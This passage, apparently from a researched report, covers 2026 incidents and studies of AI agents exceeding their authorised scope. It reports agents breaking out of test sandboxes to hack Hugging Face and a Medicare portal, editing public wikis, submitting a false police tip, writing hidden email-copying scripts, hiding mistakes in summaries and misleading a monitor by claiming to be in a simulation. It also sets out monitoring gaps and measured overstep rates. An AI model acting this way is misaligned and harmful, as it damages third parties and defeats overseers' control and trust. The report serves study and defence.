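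The first result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, and the company has described the experiments as preliminary. Applied crudely to the 700 attackers, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. On the message board, one agent's discovery was enough to equip hundreds of others, although with that reduction far fewer agents would presumably have been there to receive it.

The reviewing model is more useful because it checks an action before the software runs it, and doesn't rely on the acting model's restraint. But it is still a model, so it could misjudge an action. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to a Hugging Face repository was deceptive. OpenAI's reviewer may do better at its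 narrower job, but a limit on what a sandbox can reach works without anyone having to interpret the agent's actions.

OpenAI can't use all its product safeguards in such tests because it wants to know what a model can do without them, so the isolation around the test has to be stronger. OpenAI had built real barriers, but the agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws. This was another unenforced boundary, although OpenAI had protected it with far stronger measures than Replit had used for a typed code freeze.

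### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity separate from the Hugging Face attack. Agents in the research environment had been gaining control of more of OpenAI's own machines. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

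OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after the main break-in and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. OpenAI's tools had raised alarms before and after the attack, but none revealed it while it was going on. Even the alarm on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. An alert on the agents' outgoing traffic would have helped Hugging Face more than one covering only OpenAI's machines.

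### Other tests that crossed the line

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations, during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. Unlike in OpenAI's case, an agent in a misconfigured test may not have to defeat any barrier to get out. The developer can prevent this by checking that the sandbox is closed before the test begins.

Agents from Google and Meta also overstepped in tests run with Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The rate from those tests can't be applied to agents doing ordinary office work.

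Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. They should not be counted as further stages of it. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar behaviour, namely improvised message boards, in other incidents involving other companies' agents.

In another case, an OpenAI model posted publicly on GitHub despite instructions not to. If the model already had a working connection to GitHub, it could do this without any failure of isolation. Since the post went through, nothing effectively enforced the instruction. A read-only connection to GitHub would have prevented the post.

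Anthropic needed to configure its tests correctly, while OpenAI's sandboxes needed additional barriers that would hold if one failed. Developers also cannot count on an agent to stop when it recognises a real target. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board continued, and the one that refused did nothing to stop the others.

### Pauses and an outside investigation

OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym tests on 20 July and blocked the test from starting again. It cut most of the research environment's outgoing connections and later removed the package service from the environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still available and shut it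 down.

Developers then paused more of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. This kind of training rewards successful behaviour. At the end of August Anthropic said that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A developer that stops measuring its models' hacking skills knows less about how strong the next sandbox has to be. Stopping for a few weeks is still reasonable, provided the developer uses the time to rebuild the isolation.

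OpenAI also let outside investigators examine what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth around $400,000.

The investigators gathered better evidence over repeated visits. The roughly 285 transcripts they had at first contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, and a check of 100 randomly chosen messages indicated that the final collection covered just over 90% of what agents had done on the board. Without the larger set, the investigators would have missed the falsified commands.

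The investigation was still narrow. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked for an examination of only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost everything the investigators read dated from the later week. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, or to find out how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also acknowledged being aware, while editing, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

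Most transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the investigators could check them in several ways, but the accounts of motive and reasoning are less certain.

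METR had called for broader inquiries in late July, shortly before this investigation began. According to The Decoder, these would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR said a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI has published its own answers to both questions, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them yet.

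## Crossings discovered weeks or months later, 2026

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents in its systems and shut them out within three days. Other crossings in 2026 stayed unexplained for much longer, and most became known only after OpenAI and Anthropic began searching their old records that summer. The developers were training, testing or using these systems internally, not supplying them to customers.

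### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics website that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

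The dates, in Australian time, are as follows:

- **19 June:** the agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 am, when it is still 18 June in the United States.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, 54 days after it happened.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, 29 days later.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the case public, after another 14 days.

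The public learned of the incident 97 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about it. OpenAI found it in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it's not surprising that this took time.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and the government didn't. The agent had found a security hole in a government server, and presumably anyone else could have used it until Services Australia fixed it in September. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first, even if it needed time to check its findings.

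The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia looked at it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by phoning the agency's security staff.

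Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. It also acknowledged activity on several other Australian government websites, where its models had been looking for answers.

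Services Australia had not made these files public, but a flaw in its website left them accessible, and the crossing went undetected at the time. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the agent to use only published data. The company's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" doesn't make this clear.

### A dormant wiki and public file hosts

OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on public wikis, websites that visitors can edit. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by four outside researchers. The agents were doing web research tasks and, judging from their messages, had limited time, so they left each other answers. Willison infers that OpenAI's controls were meant to let the agents read most websites but not edit them. If so, the controls did not enforce this limit.

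The agents made their first test edits on 11 May. On 24 May they began posting lists of links on a disused German software developers' wiki. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the posts as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, including backup copies of pages after they detected the deletions. They stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return at the start of July. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator first saw the edits.

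The moderator had detected the activity almost immediately but had no obvious way to connect it with OpenAI. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. Their tasks may have ended that day, but if OpenAI stopped them because of the wiki, it knew in June and left a volunteer to clean up. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before 4 September and kept it quiet. Its sources also said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

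Another outsider, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found in September that OpenAI agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event. Researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns*. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July attack. Nobody has found evidence that the two events were connected, but an investigation in May might have led OpenAI to improve its isolation.

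On 16 September OpenAI published six reports about misbehaviour it had found during training and evaluation. In one, an unreleased model had to name lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres and cite a web page. It calculated the right answer with a program. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the model then uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. A reader who followed the link would have found support for the answer and no sign that the model had created the page.

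In another case, agents working together put a workbook on a public hosting site so that other agents could fetch it. They had been told to use only local files, but no effective control enforced this. In the lake case, no reported instruction covered uploads, so there may have been no rule against them. Neither upload is known to have harmed anyone. But a workbook on a public site can expose whatever it contains, and the company that owns the data may never learn that the copy exists.

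The earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. It now plans to publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, especially if they involve third parties. The deadlines are therefore least firm for cases like the Medicare one, where an outside organisation most needs to know about the incident.

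### A model that tried to stop

In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system during a hacking test. The test, built by the firm Irregular, required the model to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This made the task impossible, and the model tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup prevented that. It kept looking for a target and reached the internet, where it got into a third party's system, found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed account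 settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

The people who built the test had left no working exit. A safe stop requires the surrounding software to end the run when the model asks. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, therefore counts a stop request that the software ignores separately from a safe stop. Bouke's model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a task is impossible, nobody is watching, and on each attempt the agent has a probability *e* of doing something out of scope and a probability *g* of stopping safely. If these probabilities stay constant and the agent has unlimited attempts, the chance that it eventually goes out of scope is

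e / (e + g)

With an invented *e* of 1% and *g* of 4%, that comes to 20%. If the software ignores every request to stop, *g* falls to zero and the result is 100%. A limit of 100 attempts lowers this only to about 63%, compared with 20% if the stop requests work. A real agent would probably behave differently after a failed request, so these figures only illustrate why a working exit matters.

The broken exit doesn't fully excuse the model, which could have kept asking to stop or done nothing until its budget ran out. In 87% of the passages in its written reasoning, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and in only 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else. Still, Anthropic is less worried about this case than about its other three, largely because the model repeatedly tried to quit. That seems right, since the model took the appropriate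 step when it first got stuck, and the setup then kept it running for many more hours in which it could do harm.

Anthropic's four incidents involved both a missing boundary and an unenforced one. None of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack, and the configuration error defeated the isolation that everyone had intended.

Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months later. It had begun reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three breaches it disclosed that month, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The search missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the January case. Anthropic came across the batch in August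 while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own archive, although a model did the reviewing and the first search had also looked complete.

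### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11.27 pm on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, as both Anthropic and the police have confirmed. The model's job was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the murder page, it filled in the witness form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby and asked the police to get in touch.

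Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This is best classed as a missing boundary, though a false witness statement is arguably destructive. The model had permission to use random websites, and some were bound to have forms that real people rely on. A program that blocked all submissions would have been safer than a longer list of prohibited ones.

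The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police have not explained why. Anthropic said that this and its other newly reported incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had little impact because the spam filter happened to catch it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. Tribune Online, a Nigerian news site, also reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 incomplete ones in August. It gives no source,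 so these submissions are less well established than the tip.

### Why nobody noticed

The delays are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Affected organisation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, after 54 days | OpenAI emailed it on 10 September, 29 days later |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, 9 days later |
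| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | After about seven months | By early September |
| German wiki | From 24 May | Unclear; weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | A moderator saw spam on 2 June, but OpenAI's role became public on 4 September |

OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their models did, but too many for people to read. At one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, one person would need more than 2,700 years to read Anthropic's 481 million, and over 50 years to read the 9.2 million that the first scan selected. Companies therefore need software to choose which transcripts people read, and the software looks only for what somebody has thought to search for. Before July, Anthropic had apparently not searched these tests for real victims because it believed the tests had no internet connection.

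An alarm that goes off wrongly in one of every 10,000 runs will produce 100,000 false alarms in a billion runs. Staff can make the alarm less sensitive or leave many of its warnings unread, but either choice can cause them to miss a real crossing.

Many of the actions also looked ordinary. The agent in the Medicare case was supposed to visit health statistics websites such as the portal, and the Philadelphia form exists to receive tips from strangers, so a check of which websites the agents visited would have found nothing odd. To see the problem, OpenAI or Anthropic would have had to examine what the agents sent.

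The affected organisations know even less. A website's logs typically contain each visitor's network address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. They don't contain the visitor's task or the developer's name unless the agent supplies it. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review in July. Removing spam or a bad package fixes the immediate problem, so a site's staff have little reason to spend days tracing who sent it.

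Monitoring models can help with the volume, but the text they read can mislead them. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI found a similar weakness in the summaries that models write to continue long tasks. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions in these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Bouke points out that concealment makes out-of-scope actions look rarer than they are, because the hidden ones aren't counted.

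Anthropic had itself relied too heavily on what its models wrote. In July it reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that its July claims had been too strong.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

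In September, while OpenAI was still reviewing earlier escapes, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India dated this to 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. The later date fits better because OpenAI had announced by 25 September that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It would then have reacted within five days, much faster than in the Medicare case. If the earlier date is correct, the response may have taken up to three weeks.

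OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. During the pause, the company strengthened its barriers and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before restarting.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If it had done so in May and June, agents in training would have had to break through the isolation to reach the wiki. This doesn't protect against agents that employees or customers use for web research, since those need an internet connection.

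The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of the company's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its product safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, so there is no independent confirmation yet that the monitoring works better than it did in June.

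OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in September. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI found the problem before any customer could use the model, but it has published little about what the model did, so outsiders can't judge whether earlier models would have passed the same tests.

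### Email scripts that never ran

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier. After software reset an agent's context, the agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email, according to a later Hindustan Times article that quotes OpenAI's report. OpenAI says it suspects but is not certain that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection (commands hidden in the text they read).

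Nobody outside OpenAI suffered any consequences, so this was a near miss. It is still useful to know about because an alarm that monitored only outgoing messages would not have caught it; someone had to look at what the agent had written. The published account doesn't explain why the agent left the scripts unused, so it would be unwise to assume that another agent would do the same.

More cases may follow. By late October OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it has not publicly described most of this activity. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and that the company expects it to take months.

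## How many cases are recorded and how often agents overstep

Public catalogues of AI incidents contain only the cases that became known, so they omit most of the activity that OpenAI reported privately in 2026. Measuring how often agents overstep, meaning act beyond their scope, requires counting all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. So far, researchers have done this mostly in experiments.

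### Three collections of incidents

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each candidate against its linked news reports and rejected 255 because there was no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure between the agent and a person, which left 695 incidents.

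They checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents. The repositories are also incomplete. Among entries with "agent" in the title, the two covered 30 different incidents between them but shared only six.

The team classed 261 of the 695 incidents as boundary violations. The share was just under 38% at both levels of autonomy, with 170 of 453 incidents at low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and 91 of 242 at high autonomy, where the agent leads. The low-autonomy count is higher because the collection contains more of those incidents, so it doesn't show that closely supervised systems overstep more.

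The category is also broad, so not all of the 261 cases involve agents taking unauthorised actions through tools. It includes both Operator's purchase of eggs and an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot.

Kumar and colleagues built their Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records, covering events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record required a source they could open and a quotation supporting it. They excluded another 52 leads because the leads had no such source.

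Most of the registry concerns security. It has 199 responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, 86 research demonstrations, and 110 attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use. The other 92 records are failures without an attacker, and 87 of those harmed a real person or organisation.

The 92 failures include many that have little to do with chatbots or software agents. The registry's breakdowns show that 44 involve physical machines that don't use generative AI, and that in ten others the AI system did not take the action itself. That leaves 38 in which a generative system acted, 34 of them harmful. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in how they collect and classify these failures.

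Bouke applied a much stricter rule in an audit of incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. He required a report from the developer, the evaluator, a government body or a regulator, and used press coverage only for dates and background. 22 incidents qualified. In 20 of them, the agent had an effect outside its scope. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed inside the sandbox.

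Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, came from ordinary deployment. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training. This split probably has more to do with who writes formal reports than with where agents overstep. Developers have logs and staff to study them. Summer Yue and the founder of PocketOS posted their accounts on X, and neither case is on Bouke's list.

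Adding the three totals together would count some events several times. The Replit deletion, for instance, appears to be in all three collections.

### Why a catalogue can't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, and nobody has counted the runs behind these collections. The 34 harmful failures in the registry would mean a rate of about one in 29,000 if they came from a million agent runs, or about one in 290 million if they came from ten billion. The registry is consistent with either rate.

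The count of failures is unreliable too. News outlets rarely report on safeguards that work. They covered the deletion of Yue's emails partly because of her job at Meta. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes also look worse than companies that don't disclose their failures. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limitation, and that NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens.

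A single active publisher can change the share of recorded cases that involve harm, even if agents behave the same way. Kumar and colleagues looked separately at the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%.

The records also omit much of the information needed to apply the three-question test. For 390 of the registry's 487 entries, the sources don't show how any safeguard performed, so an outsider often can't tell whether a boundary was missing or existed but wasn't enforced.

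A few records of real incidents include the total number of runs or transcripts, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. Anthropic's search of its archive found about one break-in per 120 million transcripts. These rates mean little without knowing what the agents were doing and what counted as a failure. The first covers any unsanctioned action during hacking tests, while the second covers only the most serious outcome across a huge archive of mixed transcripts.

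### How a misleading trend arises

Among the same 336 registry records, the share with real harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that need approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The breakdown below, which gives the harmful cases out of all cases in each group, suggests an explanation for this increase other than autonomy itself.

| How the case became known | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
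|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsibly reported vulnerability | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Researchers usually report a vulnerability or demonstrate an attack before it harms anyone, so only 3 of the 242 records in those two rows involve harm. These records make up 76 of the 83 on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. The share of assistant records that involve harm is therefore low mostly because so many of them come from researchers.

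Within a single row, the trend mostly disappears. In failures without an attacker, harm occurred in all four cases involving assistants and in 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of reports, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

This doesn't show that autonomy is safe. A fully autonomous agent may well do more damage when it fails, but the registry can't settle that question, because whether a recorded case involved harm depends largely on how it became known. Some cells also contain only one case.

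### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents. A language model classified the posts and found 6,623 separate failures across 4,367 of them.

In 498 of those 6,623 failures, or 7.5%, the agent did work outside the task, which the study calls "unsanctioned scope expansion." The percentage is a share of the failures, not of all agent runs or posts.

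The figure also depends on where the researchers drew the lines between categories. They counted taking a consequential step without asking separately, at another 4.2%, and ignoring an explicit instruction separately, at 13.0%. Some cases of ignored instructions would presumably also count as unenforced boundaries. The classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure, but in a test against human labels it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

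The researchers showed 73 regular users of agents written scenarios of different failures and asked whether each had happened to them. How common a failure was on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. Participants' unaided recall was also a poor guide to what they had experienced. Excessive flattery had happened to 13 of the 16 people asked about it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

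The participants also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. Five of 17 had seen an agent get around a security control, but users can't report cases they don't notice, so user reports may undercount the most serious failures.

### Experiments that count every run

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what a user had authorised into 286 tasks, 242 of which are variations on the originals. For each task they specified the user's request, what counts as finishing it, and which actions go too far. In one task, the user asks for help with a code error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but it oversteps if it posts there from the user's account.

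The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

The sandbox deliberately did not block the forbidden actions, and every task could be finished in a permitted way. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents overstep when only the model's own compliance prevents it. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. A person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97.

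Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. All the test tasks were derived from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains some pressure to do so again. Many ordinary tasks contain no such pressure, so the everyday rate is probably lower. But the judge looked only for actions listed in advance and could have missed others. The runs also lasted at most five minutes, and an agent working for hours has more opportunities to overstep.

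Comparisons within the experiment are more useful than the overall figure, because the researchers could change one thing and keep the rest the same:

- **Reasoning effort made almost no difference.** Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- **Ordinary pressure was worse than an attack.** In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures and in 17.6% when the task materials contained malicious instructions.
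- **The surrounding software mattered.** GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the agent programs and 18.9% in the third.
- **Potential harm had little effect.** The rate was 17.9% when overstepping would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be chance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, but the researchers didn't assign agents to ask, so agents may have both asked more and overstepped less in runs where they were more careful. The simulated user also refused every out-of-scope proposal, while a real user who gets such questions all day might start approving them.

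*SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same overall rate for coding agents. In an audit of 10,000 runs, 19.51% of harmless requests led to unauthorised extra actions. In one scenario, the user asked only for help moving an old database to a new structure, and all four agents shown leaked production credentials. The match with 19.2% is probably a coincidence, since the scenarios were designed to elicit this behaviour and a different selection would have produced a different rate.

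In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. It overstepped 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it. This is good evidence for writing limits down, although Replit's agent broke a limit that its user had stated repeatedly. The result also makes it harder to compare tests. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent told its scope explicitly no longer has to work out the limits for itself, so a test that states the scope can make the agent look safer than it would be with a normal, less precise request.

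### When the limits drop out of the text

A limit present at the start of a session can also be missing later. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this with five models in a simulated workplace. They separately varied how urgent the task was, whether the limits were still in the text the model received, and whether the software offered a forbidden action. The models always had a permitted way to do the job. The researchers counted a violation only if the forbidden action took effect in the simulation.

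The main study covered six kinds of work, such as sorting email and arranging meetings. Each cell below is based on 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the text | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing from the text | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros occur because an agent can't take an action that the software doesn't offer. In the right-hand column, where a forbidden action was available, agents crossed the limits in 28 of 300 runs when they were given the limits and in 165 of 300 when they weren't. Urgency had a smaller effect. Among the runs without stated limits, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models overstepped slightly less often under pressure.

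The researchers then tried ten other kinds of work, including customer refunds and cloud recovery. Every task was urgent, left out the limits and made a forbidden action available. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs, and the rate ranged from 30% for the best model to 92% for the worst. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, no agent overstepped in another 250 runs.

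They also tested whether compaction, the summarising of a long conversation, was itself harmful. For four of the ten kinds of work, they compared the full conversation with two summaries. Agents overstepped in 0% of runs with the full conversation, 0% with a summary that kept the limits and 87% with a summary that left them out. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to return a live service to an earlier version, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary without the limits included the goal and the available version but not the need for approval, and the agent made the change without waiting for it.

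The 87% figure covers four kinds of work that the researchers had picked and that had high violation rates. Across all ten kinds, the figure was 62%. The researchers also removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment measures what agents do after a summary omits the limits, not how often real summaries omit them. If agent software lost the relevant limit in one of every ten long sessions, and conditions otherwise matched the test, agents would overstep in about 8.7% of long sessions.

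These results support adding the user's rules back after each compaction, but relying on that alone would be risky. In the first six kinds of work, agents crossed limits that were still in the text about once every 11 runs.

### Separating attempts from barriers

A count of violations mixes together what the model tried to do and what the surrounding software allowed. Bouke separates them with a short formula:

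e = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, *b* is the chance that such an attempt takes effect, and *e* is the chance that both happen. A deployer can lower *e* by using a model that makes fewer attempts or by putting better barriers around it, and halving either *a* or *b* halves *e*.

Calculating *b* requires a study that counted both attempts and successes. Bouke cites two. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%:

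b = 0.41 / 0.82 = 0.5

In an experiment by Ivanov (2025), a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three:

a = 23 / 25 = 0.92

b = 3 / 23 ≈ 0.13

e = 0.92 × 0.13 ≈ 0.12

Ivanov's model attempted prohibited actions slightly more often than the model in the other study, but it succeeded in only 12% of runs, compared with 41%, because fewer of its attempts took effect. A company that moved this model to a system with no barriers could expect violations in about 92% of comparable runs. With only 25 runs, the estimate is rough, and one more success would have raised *b* to 0.17.

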